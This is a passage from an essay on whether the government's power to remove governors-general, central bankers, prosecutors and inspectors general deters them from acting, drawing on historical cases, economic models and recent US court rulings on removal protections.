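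Fear of losing his job is the obvious explanation for Ogio's change of mind, but there were other possible reasons. O'Neill commanded a large majority, and a governor-general normally appoints whoever does. Parliament had also passed laws after the judgment meant to validate O'Neill's position. An adviser could have told Ogio in good faith that O'Neill now had the stronger claim. The Supreme Court disagreed and ruled for Somare again in May 2012. An election that year settled the dispute, and O'Neill became prime minister with Somare's support.

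### Byng in Canada, 1926

Lord Byng became governor-general of Canada in 1921, on the advice of British ministers. He quarrelled with the prime minister, William Lyon Mackenzie King, in June 1926, but King had no direct way to remove him.

King led a minority government and was facing a vote of censure over corruption in the customs service. He asked Byng for a dissolution to avoid the vote. Byng thought that the opposition leader, Arthur Meighen, should have the chance to form a government first, since Meighen's Conservatives had won more seats at the election eight months earlier. He told King this in several conversations over three days. King urged him to consult London, but Byng, who was a British appointee, refused to bring Britain into a Canadian question.

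King resigned on 28 June and Meighen took over. Within days Meighen lost a vote in the House by one, and Byng had to grant him the election he had refused King. King campaigned partly on Byng's conduct and won, then went to that autumn's Imperial Conference. Byng's dispute with King, who had no power to remove him, helped bring about the reform that made later governors-general removable by their prime ministers.

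Byng spoke openly, but his case is weaker evidence about warnings than it looks, because neither side can easily surprise the other in a dispute over a dissolution. The prime minister has to ask for the dissolution, and the governor-general has to answer.

### Game in New South Wales, 1932

Sir Philip Game is the closest comparison with Kerr, because he too dismissed a head of government who had a majority in the lower house. Unlike Kerr, he first gave that leader, Jack Lang, a chance to comply or resign. On 12 May 1932 he asked Lang to show that the circular to public servants was lawful or withdraw it. When Lang would do neither, Game told him that ministers who were not prepared to keep within the law had a duty to resign. Lang refused to resign, and Game dismissed him on 13 May.

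Lang had about a day between the first letter and his dismissal, roughly the notice Kerr thought too dangerous to give. Lang could do little in that time, because only the British government could have Game removed. It had declined to intervene in 1926, when Lang sent his attorney-general to London to complain about Game's predecessor. By 1932 Lang had also defaulted on interest payments to British bondholders, which is unlikely to have made the government more willing to help him.

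Lang did not change his mind after the warning, but it left a written record of Game's demand and Lang's refusal, so nobody could say that Game had hidden his intentions. Lang left office quietly and lost the election in June.

Security of tenure is a plausible reason for Game's openness, but there were others. He could ask Lang to withdraw a document, which would take a minute, whereas Kerr wanted Whitlam to call an election he had sworn not to call. Game was also patient by temperament and had resisted months of public pressure to dismiss Lang. A governor with a different temperament but the same security might have dismissed Lang without warning.

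### Gibbs in Rhodesia, 1965

Sir Humphrey Gibbs was governor of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony whose white minority largely governed itself. Only the Queen, on British advice, could remove him. On 11 November 1965 the prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence without Britain's consent, to avoid moving towards majority rule.

British ministers had warned Ian Smith, the Rhodesian prime minister, for more than a year that they would treat a unilateral declaration of independence as rebellion. On 11 November 1965, the day Smith made the declaration, the governor, Sir Humphrey Gibbs, announced that Smith and his ministers no longer held office. Gibbs was passing on a decision made in the Queen's name, which the British government had prepared in case Smith went ahead.

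Smith ignored it. His government cut off Gibbs's telephones, withdrew his official cars and stopped his salary. It appointed its own substitute for the governor under a new constitution. Gibbs refused to leave Government House and stayed there for more than three and a half years, lawfully in office but without any power. He resigned in June 1969, after the mostly white electorate had voted for a republic.

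Gibbs's position was as secure as British law could make it, and Smith had no legal way to retaliate. But Gibbs had nobody in Rhodesia to carry out his decision. The army, police and civil service kept working for Smith. Gibbs himself had asked officials and the security forces to stay at their posts and keep order, which was sensible advice for avoiding bloodshed but also kept Smith's government running. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, had publicly ruled out using force. Rhodesia's judges also stayed on, and by the end of 1968 they had accepted the regime as lawful, although the Privy Council had held that it was not.

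In New South Wales, by contrast, public servants treated Lang as an ordinary citizen from the moment Game dismissed him, and public servants in Canberra did the same to Whitlam when Kerr dismissed him in 1975. Neither Game nor Kerr had soldiers to enforce his decision. Both relied on people expecting everyone else to treat it as final, and that expectation did not depend on how hard Game or Kerr was to remove.

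| Crisis | Could the government remove the holder? | Warning | Who moved first | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu, 2013 | Yes, through the monarch | Notice of the sitting; none known of dismissal | Probably Telavi, by announcing a removal | Parliament voted Telavi out; Italeli stayed |
| Pakistan, 1953 | Yes in law; the army protected him | None | Ghulam Mohammad | Recall attempt failed; the assembly was dissolved the next year |
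| Western Nigeria, 1962 | He held office at the monarch's pleasure | From Akintola's party; none known from the governor | Aderemi | Federal emergency; Akintola returned and Aderemi lost his post |
| Papua New Guinea, 2011 | Yes, by suspension at home | Not applicable: Ogio followed a court ruling | Ogio, by swearing in Somare's ministers | Suspended, then reinstated after recognising O'Neill |
| Canada, 1926 | No | Yes, over three days | King, by asking for a dissolution | King resigned, then won the election |
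| New South Wales, 1932 | No | Yes, about a day, in writing | Game | Lang left office and lost the election |
| Rhodesia, 1965 | Not lawfully | Yes, mainly from London | Smith, by declaring independence | Smith ignored his dismissal |

### How much can so few cases show?

Byng and Game, whom their governments could not remove, gave open warnings, while Ghulam Mohammad and Kerr, who could be recalled, did not. This fits the argument about warnings, but four cases are too few to be confident that tenure mattered. If it made no difference and two of the four holders gave warnings, there would still be a one in six chance that those two were the secure ones.

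The other cases don't help much. Nobody knows what Aderemi or Italeli said in private, Ogio had no dismissal to warn of, and Gibbs was carrying out a British decision. The three secure holders also differ from the removable ones in that all were British appointees, and two of them acted before 1933, when a governor could expect more deference. Ghulam Mohammad might have staged his coup even with a guaranteed term.

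A more serious problem is that historians notice these cases because something went wrong. If a governor-general quietly warns a prime minister, and the prime minister gives way, there is no crisis to record. If a governor-general says nothing for fear of recall, there is usually no crisis either, though the government goes further than it should. Missing the first kind of case would make removable holders of reserve powers seem less able to warn than they are, and missing the second would make them seem bolder. It is not known which kind is more common.

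Even visible crises can go unstudied. Twomey observes that Australians have inferred the scope of the reserve powers largely from the dismissals of Lang and Whitlam. Twomey's *The Veiled Sceptre*, which draws on the Royal Archives, describes large crises in small countries, most of which scholars had missed. Adding these cases would still leave out disputes that never became crises.

A few cases can still disprove a claim that something always or never happens. Aderemi and Italeli both acted although they held office at the monarch's pleasure, and Italeli kept his post, so the possibility of removal does not always stop a holder from acting. Aderemi moved first and lost, so moving first does not guarantee a win. Ogio's reversal within five days makes it hard to dismiss Stanley's fear as imaginary. Rhodesia shows that a holder with a secure position will not necessarily be obeyed.

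## Does the power to remove a watchdog stop it from acting?

Governors-general rarely face a crisis, but central bankers, prosecutors and inspectors displease governments fairly often, and many governments can remove them. Their experience is a better guide to what a power of removal does to the people who work under it. It can affect them in three ways:

- Selection: the government appoints people it expects to comply.
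- Anticipatory compliance: a holder avoids acts that would cost them the office.
- Removal after the act: a holder does something the government dislikes and loses the office for it.

Counting dismissals can be badly misleading, because only the removal of a watchdog who has already acted reliably leaves a public record. An appointee who agrees with the government has no dispute to record, and one who is afraid of being removed has good reason to describe that fear as prudence. A government that has fired nobody in twenty years may respect its watchdogs, or it may have watchdogs who never challenge it.

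The effect of choosing who sits on a watchdog is sometimes visible. In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law. The ABA Journal describes this as part of a campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists. That September Stephen Miran, a White House economic adviser, joined the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He took unpaid leave from his White House post rather than resigning, according to Democracy Docket's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump's Attempt to Fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook*. At his first meeting he voted for an interest rate cut twice as large as the one his 11 colleagues supported. Miran may sincerely have thought that rates were too high, but a government can get the votes it wants by appointing people who already agree with it.

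A prime minister can also misjudge an appointee, as Whitlam did with Kerr, because nobody can be sure how a person will behave in a future crisis.

### A central bank that the government can override

Economists have studied anticipatory compliance most closely in central banks. A government that promises low inflation may later be tempted to break that promise to stimulate the economy. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving control of interest rates to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. But such a banker may do too little for employment when a severe shock hits.

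Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a government that can override its central banker and set policy itself, but only at a cost, such as political embarrassment or a slow parliamentary procedure. In normal times the banker does what they think best. In a severe shock they move towards what the government wants, just far enough that an override would not be worth its cost. The government therefore never uses its power, but the power still changes what the banker does. Lohmann found that the best cost of override is above zero but not prohibitive, because a government that can never intervene loses flexibility in emergencies.

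A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose policy is a number, *x*. The government wants 0 and the holder wants 10. Leaving the policy at *x* gives the government a loss of *x*², the squared distance from 0. Overriding the holder brings the policy back to 0 but costs *c*. The government therefore overrides only when:

*x*² > *c*

The holder can set policy no higher than the square root of *c*. If *c* is 9, the limit is 3. If *c* is 100, the limit is 10, which is the policy the holder wants, so more protection makes no difference.

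Compliance is also hard to detect in the model. When *c* is 9, a holder who wants 10 chooses 3, and so does one who wants 3, so an outsider sees the same policy and no override in either case. If the government had appointed someone who wanted 1, it would get 1 however high *c* was, so even strong protection against removal does not protect against the government's choice of appointee.

If a change in the economy moves the government's preferred policy from 0 to 8 while *c* stays at 9, the holder can set policy at 10, because those two policies are only 2 apart. Holders have the most freedom when they and the government nearly agree. That may be tolerable for interest rates, but it is a bad property in an emergency power, which exists for the occasions when the holder and the government disagree most.

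Dismissing a prime minister is also difficult because it can't be done in part, whereas a central banker who would like to raise rates by a full point can settle for a quarter. If the governor-general's only choices are 0 and 10, acting gives the government a loss of 100, so it will override whenever *c* is below 100.

| Cost of override (*c*) | Furthest a rate-setter can go | What a holder can do if the only choices are 0 and 10 |
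|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 9 | 3 | Nothing |
| 64 | 8 | Nothing |
| 100 | 10 | Act |

Moderate protection gives a central banker moderate independence. In the all-or-nothing case, everything short of full protection is wasted.

In Lohmann's model, the government also moves last, after seeing the central banker's decision, whereas a dismissed prime minister can no longer seek the governor-general's recall. The model fits prosecutors and inspectors better, since their investigations take months and a government can stop them before they finish.

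Nobody in the simplified model ever loses their job, because the holder knows *c* exactly. Real holders have to guess. Suppose the government knows *c*, but the holder knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A policy of *x* then has an *x*²/100 chance of provoking an override. If the holder's own loss is the squared distance from 10, the expected loss is:

(1 − *x*²/100)(10 − *x*)² + (*x*²/100) × 100

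This is smallest when *x* is 5. The holder goes half as far as they would like, and the government overrides them one time in four. Overrides make the news, but nobody reports the caution that leads the holder to choose 5 every time. A holder who also minded losing the salary would choose less than 5.

### What the turnover of central bank governors reveals

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992), compares 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored each central bank's legal independence and counted how often its governor changed. Argentina had the highest turnover, with 0.93 changes of governor a year, or one about every 13 months. Iceland had the lowest, with 0.03 a year, or one about every 33 years.

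In industrial countries, inflation was lower where central banks had more legal independence. In developing countries, legal independence made no visible difference, but inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often. This is probably because some governments ignored the written protections, so turnover was a better measure of how secure a governor was.

Turnover still counts only departures, and the three economists acknowledged that a subservient central bank governor may stay in office for a long time. In Iceland, for example, inflation passed 80 per cent in 1983 under a governor who served for more than three decades.

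Causation may also run the other way, from inflation to turnover. Axel Dreher, Jakob de Haan and Jan-Egbert Sturm (2008), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*, followed governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation made a governor more likely to be replaced. Sturm and de Haan had found in earlier work on developing countries that the link between turnover and inflation depended heavily on a few countries with very high inflation. The correlation is real, but it doesn't show how much of the inflation came from governors who feared for their jobs.

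On 18 March 2021 Naci Ağbal, the governor of Turkey's central bank, raised its main interest rate from 17 to 19 per cent. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who holds that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed him two days later. Ağbal was the third governor to lose the post in under two years. His successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, had criticised high rates in a newspaper column. Kavcıoğlu left the rate alone for six months and then cut it to 14 per cent by December. Official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022, though soaring world energy prices contributed. Ağbal had known what happened to his two predecessors and raised the rate anyway, so fear did not stop him, but Erdoğan got lower rates by replacing him.

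Governments can also put pressure on a central banker without threatening dismissal. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Thomas Drechsel (2024) identified such pressure using archival records of meetings and calls between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, together with Richard Nixon's well-documented campaign for easier money before the 1972 election. He found that it raised prices persistently but had no lasting effect on output. Nixon could not simply fire the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, an old ally whom he had appointed. Some of what looks like fear of removal in other countries may also be loyalty or persuasion.

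### Catching anticipatory compliance

To separate fear from selection, a researcher needs to watch the same person as the risk of removal rises and falls. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon did this with Pennsylvania trial judges, who face a vote every ten years on whether they keep their seats. They examined 22,095 criminal sentences from the 1990s and found that judges became harsher as their own vote approached. They attributed at least 1,818 years of imprisonment in these cases to the timing of these votes.

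The judges had already been appointed, so how they were selected cannot explain a change that follows the electoral calendar. Few were in serious danger of losing, and anyone counting removals would have concluded that they had nothing to fear. But voters could remove them, and voters notice a lenient sentence far more readily than a harsh one. Sentences, like interest rates, can also be changed by small amounts, and a judge can add a few months without anyone remarking on it. The study is good evidence that fear of removal changes behaviour by degrees, but much weaker evidence that it would stop someone from taking a single drastic step.

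### Archibald Cox and the cost of firing a prosecutor

In May 1973 the US attorney general, Elliot Richardson, appointed Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor, to investigate the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. Richardson promised the Senate that he would remove Cox only for "extraordinary improprieties". Cox demanded recordings of President Nixon's conversations, and by October two courts had ruled in his favour. Nixon instead offered written summaries, which a senator would check against the tapes, and told Cox to seek nothing more.

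Cox refused at a televised press conference on Saturday 20 October. Nixon ordered Richardson to fire him, and Richardson resigned. Richardson's deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The third in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that evening.

The public sent Washington hundreds of thousands of telegrams over the following days, and members of Congress introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon. On 23 October he agreed to surrender the tapes that Cox had demanded. By 1 November a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, had been named, and he was better protected than Cox because Nixon had promised not to remove him without a consensus among eight congressional leaders. Jaworski went to the Supreme Court for more tapes and won unanimously in July 1974. Nixon resigned on 9 August, less than ten months after firing Cox.

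Nixon evidently misjudged *c*. Opinion polls would not have shown him how badly, because his approval rating had already fallen from about two-thirds in January to about 30 per cent, and the firing moved it by only a few points. The political damage came through Congress. Firing Cox also didn't end his work, because the court order for the tapes remained in force and Jaworski kept Cox's staff. A governor-general who is recalled before acting leaves nothing comparable in place.

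In November 1973 a federal judge ruled that firing Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor, had been illegal, though Cox was not asking for his job back. The guarantee against his removal had not kept him in office, but it had forced Nixon to lose two senior officials publicly before he found a third who would break it.

A removal can draw attention to an allegation even when the allegation is partly wrong. Lamido Sanusi, the governor of Nigeria's central bank, told senators in early 2014 that the state oil company had failed to hand over about $20 billion. Removing him required the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so President Goodluck Jonathan suspended him instead, with less than four months left in Sanusi's term. The suspension made Sanusi far better known. An audit released the next year concluded that the company owed at least $1.48 billion, a small fraction of his figure.

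Famous cases like these exaggerate how often removal backfires, since a firing that successfully buries an investigation is unlikely to become famous.

### The inspectors general of 2025

Congress created inspectors general in 1978 to look for fraud, waste and abuse in government departments. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent and may remove them, but has to tell Congress why. In April 2020 Trump fired Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had alerted Congress the previous September to a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. By then the House of Representatives had impeached Trump over the matter and the Senate had acquitted him, so the firing could punish Atkinson but came too late to stop the complaint. Trump gave Congress the 30 days' notice the law required and put Atkinson on leave in the meantime.

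In 2022 Congress restricted that use of leave and required the notice to include detailed, case-specific reasons. But on 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House emailed about 17 inspectors general to dismiss them, citing "changing priorities". It gave Congress no advance notice and no detailed reasons.

Eight of the fired inspectors sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, reasoning that he could give the proper notice and fire them again 30 days later. Leading senators of both parties had asked for an explanation in January, but the firings drew nothing like the reaction to Cox's. Cox was well known, and Nixon had removed him in the middle of a case the country was watching, whereas few Americans could have named any of the inspectors and nobody could point to an inquiry that the firings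 were meant to stop.

Firing so many people at the start of a term is better explained as a way to open their posts to new appointees than as punishment. But it also showed the remaining inspectors what they risked. One of them, Paul Martin, was inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, which the administration was dismantling. On 10 February his office reported that staff cuts and a funding freeze had made it hard to monitor $8.2 billion in unspent humanitarian aid. The White House fired him the next day without giving a reason.

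Martin published seventeen days after his colleagues lost their jobs, so he almost certainly knew the risk. He may also have expected to lose his post whatever he wrote. The threat of dismissal restrains watchdogs only if complying would save their jobs, so a government that fires them indiscriminately gives them less reason to comply.

No one knows how many other inspectors softened a report or avoided a subject in 2025. Finding out would require a design like the Pennsylvania one, comparing the same inspectors' work before and after the firings, but the administration removed many of the inspectors whose later work would have been worth comparing.

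### Officials who serve at another's pleasure

American judges have argued for ninety years about whether a removable official can be independent. In July 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt asked William Humphrey, a Republican on the Federal Trade Commission whose term ran until 1938, to resign. Roosevelt had no complaint about Humphrey's conduct. The Supreme Court quotes his later explanation that he did not feel "your mind and my mind go along together" on the commission's policies. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt removed him in October. Humphrey died four months later, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

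In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the US Supreme Court considered a law that allowed members of the Federal Trade Commission to be removed for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The government's lawyers argued that Congress had secured the commission's independence in other ways, by staggering the members' terms and reserving seats for more than one party. The court disagreed, holding that someone who serves only at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" against that person's will.

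The judges treated it as obvious that an official may comply in advance with the wishes of someone who can remove him, and so can't be depended upon to be independent. Such an official may still be independent on occasion. Humphrey himself had been stubborn, though he also believed that the law protected him.

The Court abandoned the precedent on 29 June 2026. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two Democrats Trump had removed from the FTC, had sued to get her post back. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove FTC commissioners, because they exercise executive power on his behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

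On the same day the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Trump had announced in August 2025 that he was firing Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denies. Fed governors have 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out the ruling, which Cook won by five votes to four:

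- The restriction on removing Fed governors is constitutional, because the Fed follows a tradition of independent national banks that dates from the 1790s.
- A governor is entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing. Trump had given Cook neither.
- Courts may review the president's reasons and keep a governor in office while they do so.
- "Cause" requires a substantial threshold, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The Court did not define it further.

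The majority objected that the government's position would have let a president remove a governor "at any time, for any reason" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Clarence Thomas answered in dissent that the Court had never before upheld an injunction blocking a president's removal of an executive officer.

The ruling did not settle whether Trump could fire Cook, and a footnote left him free to try again with proper notice. Tucker and Wiseman (2026), in *Trump tries again to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook*, report that he tried again within weeks. The White House sent Cook a letter in August, giving her until the 26th to respond. She is accused of describing homes in both Michigan and Atlanta as her primary residence in 2021, before she joined the Fed, which can secure a cheaper loan. Irwin (2026), in *Fed governor Lisa Cook*, reports that her lawyers called the Atlanta entry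 "an entirely inadvertent oversight" and said she had told the lender she wanted a mortgage for a holiday home.

In October Trump set up a committee to hold a hearing on Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Its three members are his chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. On 17 November her lawyer replied that the committee was a façade for a decision already made (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The White House had told her that the committee might draw adverse inferences if she stayed away. *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) gives the hearing date as 14 December. Cook remains in office, and on 20 November she gave a conference address as a governor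 (Cook, *Speech by Governor Cook on the U.S. economy in global context*, 2026).

Cook says Trump wants her out because she would not bow to pressure over interest rates. If she is right, she is another official whom the threat of removal did not deter, though she has had much more legal protection than Atkinson or Martin. Her case also exposes a weakness in that protection. A president who may remove an official only for cause has a reason to look for one, and outsiders can find it hard to tell an honest inquiry into misconduct from a pretext. The courts have yet to establish the facts about her mortgages. Even if she wins, she will have spent well over a year defending her job, and future governors may want to avoid the same experience.

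### The case for removable officials

The US Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) did not see fear of removal as a defect. It reasoned that voters choose the president, the president answers for the officials who carry out the law, and those officials must therefore answer to the president. James Madison called this "the chain of dependence" in 1789. If a commissioner whom nobody can remove makes a bad decision, the majority argued, voters have no one to punish. It added that officials free of the president are seldom free of everyone, and often become more subservient to Congress.

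This argument is strong for officials who carry out a government's policy. The FTC mainly polices businesses, and a president elected to change how it does so has a reasonable complaint if commissioners appointed by a predecessor can stop him. The argument is much weaker for a watchdog whose job is to investigate the president, because the official would answer to the person under investigation. Voters could still punish a president who fired such an official, but they would first have to learn what the official was about to find.

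Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked in her dissent why the principle should apply to every agency except the one that sets interest rates. The majority relied on history to answer her. An economist would more likely say that the temptation to cut rates before an election is unusually strong and the damage unusually well documented. But the temptation to remove one's own investigator is surely at least as strong.

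J. Edgar Hoover's career shows what can go wrong when nobody dares to remove an official. He ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and its predecessor from 1924 until he died in 1972. Any president could lawfully have fired him, but he was popular and kept files on politicians, so removing him looked too dangerous. During his tenure, his agents bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and tried to disrupt lawful political groups.

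In 1976 Congress limited future FBI directors to ten years in office but left the president free to fire them sooner. President Trump fired James Comey in May 2017, while Comey's agents were investigating links between Russia and Trump's election campaign. Eight days later the Justice Department appointed a special counsel, Robert Mueller, to take over the investigation.

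## How could the holder be protected, and who would then check the holder?

A governor-general whom the prime minister could not quickly remove could more safely warn the prime minister before dismissing them. The same protection would also shield a governor-general who dismissed prime ministers for bad reasons. Reformers can make a recall slower, make it more politically damaging for the prime minister, or give control of it to somebody else. Pakistan is a useful test of all these ideas because a governor-general there did abuse the office.

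### Pakistan's Constituent Assembly, 1954

In September 1954, seventeen months after Ghulam Mohammad dismissed Nazimuddin, the Constituent Assembly amended Pakistan's interim constitution so that the governor-general could act only on ministers' advice. On 24 October, Ghulam Mohammad declared an emergency and dissolved the Assembly. Its president, Maulvi Tamizuddin Khan, sued and won in the Chief Court of Sindh, but the Federal Court reversed the decision. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir reasoned that the Assembly's laws, including the one under which Khan had sued, had needed the governor-general's assent all along. By that reasoning, nobody could legally limit Ghulam Mohammad's powers without his consent.

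Quick recall, which the former senator Hamer defends with this sort of governor-general in mind, was already in place under Ghulam Mohammad and did not stop him. He escaped it in 1953 by acting before he could be recalled, and by 1954 he had the army's support and the prime minister was too weak to try to recall him. Removal by a vote of parliament would also have failed, because he could dissolve parliament before it voted. Any design that relies on parliament to remove the holder must also prevent the holder from dissolving parliament.

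Pakistan's later presidents are a better test of how a secure holder behaves. General Zia-ul-Haq, the military ruler of the 1980s, gave the presidency the power to dismiss the prime minister and dissolve parliament. Removing a president required a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. According to MEED's *PAKISTAN* (1997), presidents used the power against four prime ministers in eight years, the last of them Benazir Bhutto in November 1996. The president who dismissed her, Farooq Leghari, came from her own party.

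An emergency power used every two years has become an ordinary political weapon. Secure tenure only partly explains this, since the army was involved in several of the dismissals. In April 1997 parliament abolished the power, with no votes against in either house. The change did not protect Nawaz Sharif, the prime minister who had pushed it through, and the army overthrew him in 1999.

### A fixed delay, or a pause after a warning

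Under a fixed delay, the monarch would act on advice to recall a governor-general only after a set period, say 30 days. The prime minister could still have the governor-general removed, but not in time to escape a dismissal that was days away. The palace would no longer have to delay a recall by raising queries, and nobody could accuse the monarch of stalling to help one side.

A prime minister could get round the rule by asking for a recall early. If the rule had applied in 1975 and Whitlam had advised Kerr's recall on 16 October, the day the Senate first put off the budget, Kerr would have stayed in office until 15 November, past the last date on which he could have forced an election before Christmas. But if Whitlam had asked a month earlier, when he and Kerr were in Port Moresby, the delay would have run out just as the crisis began. A request in September would have looked unprovoked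 and done Whitlam more political damage, but a sufficiently suspicious prime minister might accept that.

A delay also leaves the holder with full powers after they learn when they must leave. Ghulam Mohammad would have needed only one of the 30 days to use those powers.

A narrower rule would leave recall as quick as it is now until the governor-general gave the prime minister a written warning. That warning would suspend recall until its deadline passed. Under this rule, Kerr could have given Whitlam twenty-four hours' warning without risking his own job. The two might still race to act first, but it is much better for a governor-general to rush a warning than a dismissal, because a warning leaves the prime minister a choice.

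A governor-general could abuse this protection by issuing a warning only to block a recall, then issuing another when the first expired. Drafters could allow one warning in each dispute, limit it to perhaps a week, and require the governor-general to specify the step that would prevent a dismissal. Somebody would have to rule quickly on whether a warning met these conditions. Judges can work that fast. In October 1994 the Court of Appeal of Solomon Islands received questions on a Friday about the dismissal of a prime minister and answered them the next day.

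Adding either rule to section 2 of the Australian Constitution would require a referendum, and Australian voters have approved only eight of the 45 amendments put to them.

### Ken Parish's request to the palace

Parish looks for a way to avoid a referendum in his article for Club Troppo. He proposes that the leaders of all the main parties make a joint request to the monarch at a time when no crisis is in sight. It would cover one situation, in which a governor-general has warned a prime minister of dismissal and the prime minister responds by advising a recall. Before acting, the monarch would obtain written advice from at least two recently retired Chief Justices of Australia on three questions:

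- Do the constitutional conditions for dismissing the prime minister exist?
- Would a dismissal be consistent with convention in all the circumstances?
- Did the governor-general give an appropriate warning, at an appropriate time?

Depending on the answers, the monarch might delay the recall until the deadline in the warning had passed. The prime minister would keep formal control but could not act as quickly, and would suffer serious political damage if two former chief justices sided with the governor-general.

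Parish's scheme improves on a simple delay because it tests the governor-general's reasons before the dismissal. But it protects only a governor-general who has given a warning, so it would not help one who chose to surprise the prime minister, as Ghulam Mohammad did with Nazimuddin.

A commenter on the article objected that the only democratic way to change a constitution is to amend it. Parish answered that his scheme would leave the monarch's legal powers unchanged. He is right about the law, but this also makes the scheme fragile. A later prime minister could advise the King to ignore the earlier party leaders' request, and the King would have to choose between that request and the advice of a sitting minister. Parish explains in the same discussion that the federal parliament cannot bind its successors, and a letter from party leaders could hardly bind them if a statute cannot.

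There are also practical difficulties. In November 1975 Australia had no living retired Chief Justice. Barwick was still in office, and his predecessor, Sir Owen Dixon, had died in 1972. There have been more retired Chief Justices since voters approved a retirement age of 70 for judges in 1977, but two retired lawyers would still have to agree within days about conventions that constitutional scholars have disputed for half a century.

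### Removal rules in three Pacific realms

Papua New Guinea, Tuvalu and Solomon Islands all put the removal of the governor-general into their written constitutions, and they chose very different rules.

In Papua New Guinea, parliament nominates the governor-general by secret ballot, and either the cabinet or an absolute majority of parliament can have the governor-general dismissed. Removal for illness is harder. The text in ElectionAccess' *Papua New Guinea* requires two medical practitioners, a report by the Speaker and a decision of parliament before the cabinet can advise the monarch to remove a governor-general who is ill. This gives a sick governor-general more protection than one who defies the cabinet. Parliament's nomination did not protect Ogio in 2011, when the cabinet's side could suspend him domestically within hours.

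The same quick procedure served the country better in 1991. A tribunal had found the deputy prime minister, Ted Diro, guilty on dozens of misconduct charges, but the governor-general, Sir Serei Eri, refused to dismiss him. The prime minister, Rabbie Namaliu, advised the Queen to remove Eri, who resigned. If Namaliu had needed the votes of two-thirds of parliament, in which Diro led a party, Eri might have stayed in office.

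Tuvalu's new constitution of 2023 still allows the governor-general to be removed on the advice of the prime minister, who must first consult members of parliament but does not need their agreement. The consultation adds a little time and some risk of a leak, but the prime minister keeps control. In June 1994 a new government removed Sir Tomu Sione less than seven months after his appointment.

A Tuvaluan prime minister also chooses the governor-general, and rules about removal would not limit that power. After by-elections in 2003, the government appeared to have lost its majority, and eight of the 15 members of parliament asked the governor-general to let them test whether it had. The cabinet advised him to wait until November. In the High Court of Tuvalu's *Amasone v Attorney General* (2003), the chief justice rejected the argument that the cabinet had lost its right to advise along with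 its majority, because only a vote in parliament could show that the majority had gone. He treated whether the governor-general could summon parliament regardless of that advice as a separate question, and gave directions on how the governor-general should proceed if he acted on his own judgment. One of the eight, Faimalaga Luka, who had become Speaker in June, became governor-general in September. Whatever the prime minister intended, the appointment took an opponent out of parliament.

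Solomon Islands gives its governor-general by far the strongest protection of the three. The monarch appoints parliament's nominee for a five-year term, renewable once. Removal requires misbehaviour, or another cause that parliament has set in advance, and the votes of two-thirds of all members, which is 34 in a parliament of 50.

The rule requires both cause and a two-thirds vote in parliament, which reformers often propose separately. Requiring cause stops a prime minister from removing a governor-general just for being inconvenient. By itself, this protection is weak if the prime minister decides what counts as cause. If a court decides, the process is slow, as Lisa Cook's long dispute over her seat at the US Federal Reserve shows. Requiring a two-thirds vote takes control away from the prime minister and gives the opposition a veto. It also forces the prime minister to act in public,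 while parliament is sitting.

How well the veto protects a governor-general depends on the last election, and it can fail when the government is strongest. Whitlam was about twenty votes short of two-thirds of the House in 1975, so he could not have removed Kerr under such a rule. After that December's election, Fraser held 91 of the 127 seats, more than enough to remove a governor-general if the rule counted only the House.

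### Would a secure governor-general intervene? Solomon Islands, 2026

In March 2026, 19 members of the governing coalition in Solomon Islands, 12 of them ministers, joined the opposition. The prime minister, Jeremiah Manele, refused to call parliament, where he faced a motion of no confidence. International IDEA's *Prime Minister refuses to convene parliament* (2026) describes how this let him keep governing without a vote. The opposition said it held 28 of the 50 seats and asked the governor-general, Sir David Tiva Kapu, to summon parliament himself.

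Neither side could remove Kapu. Manele had at most 22 supporters, 12 fewer than he needed, and he would have had to call the parliament he was avoiding. If fear of recall were the main thing that keeps governors-general from acting, Kapu should have been free to act. The crisis ran as follows:

- March: Kapu refuses the opposition's request. The Lowy Institute's *Solomon Islands on the edge, again* (2026) reports that he cited an earlier Court of Appeal precedent against intervening.
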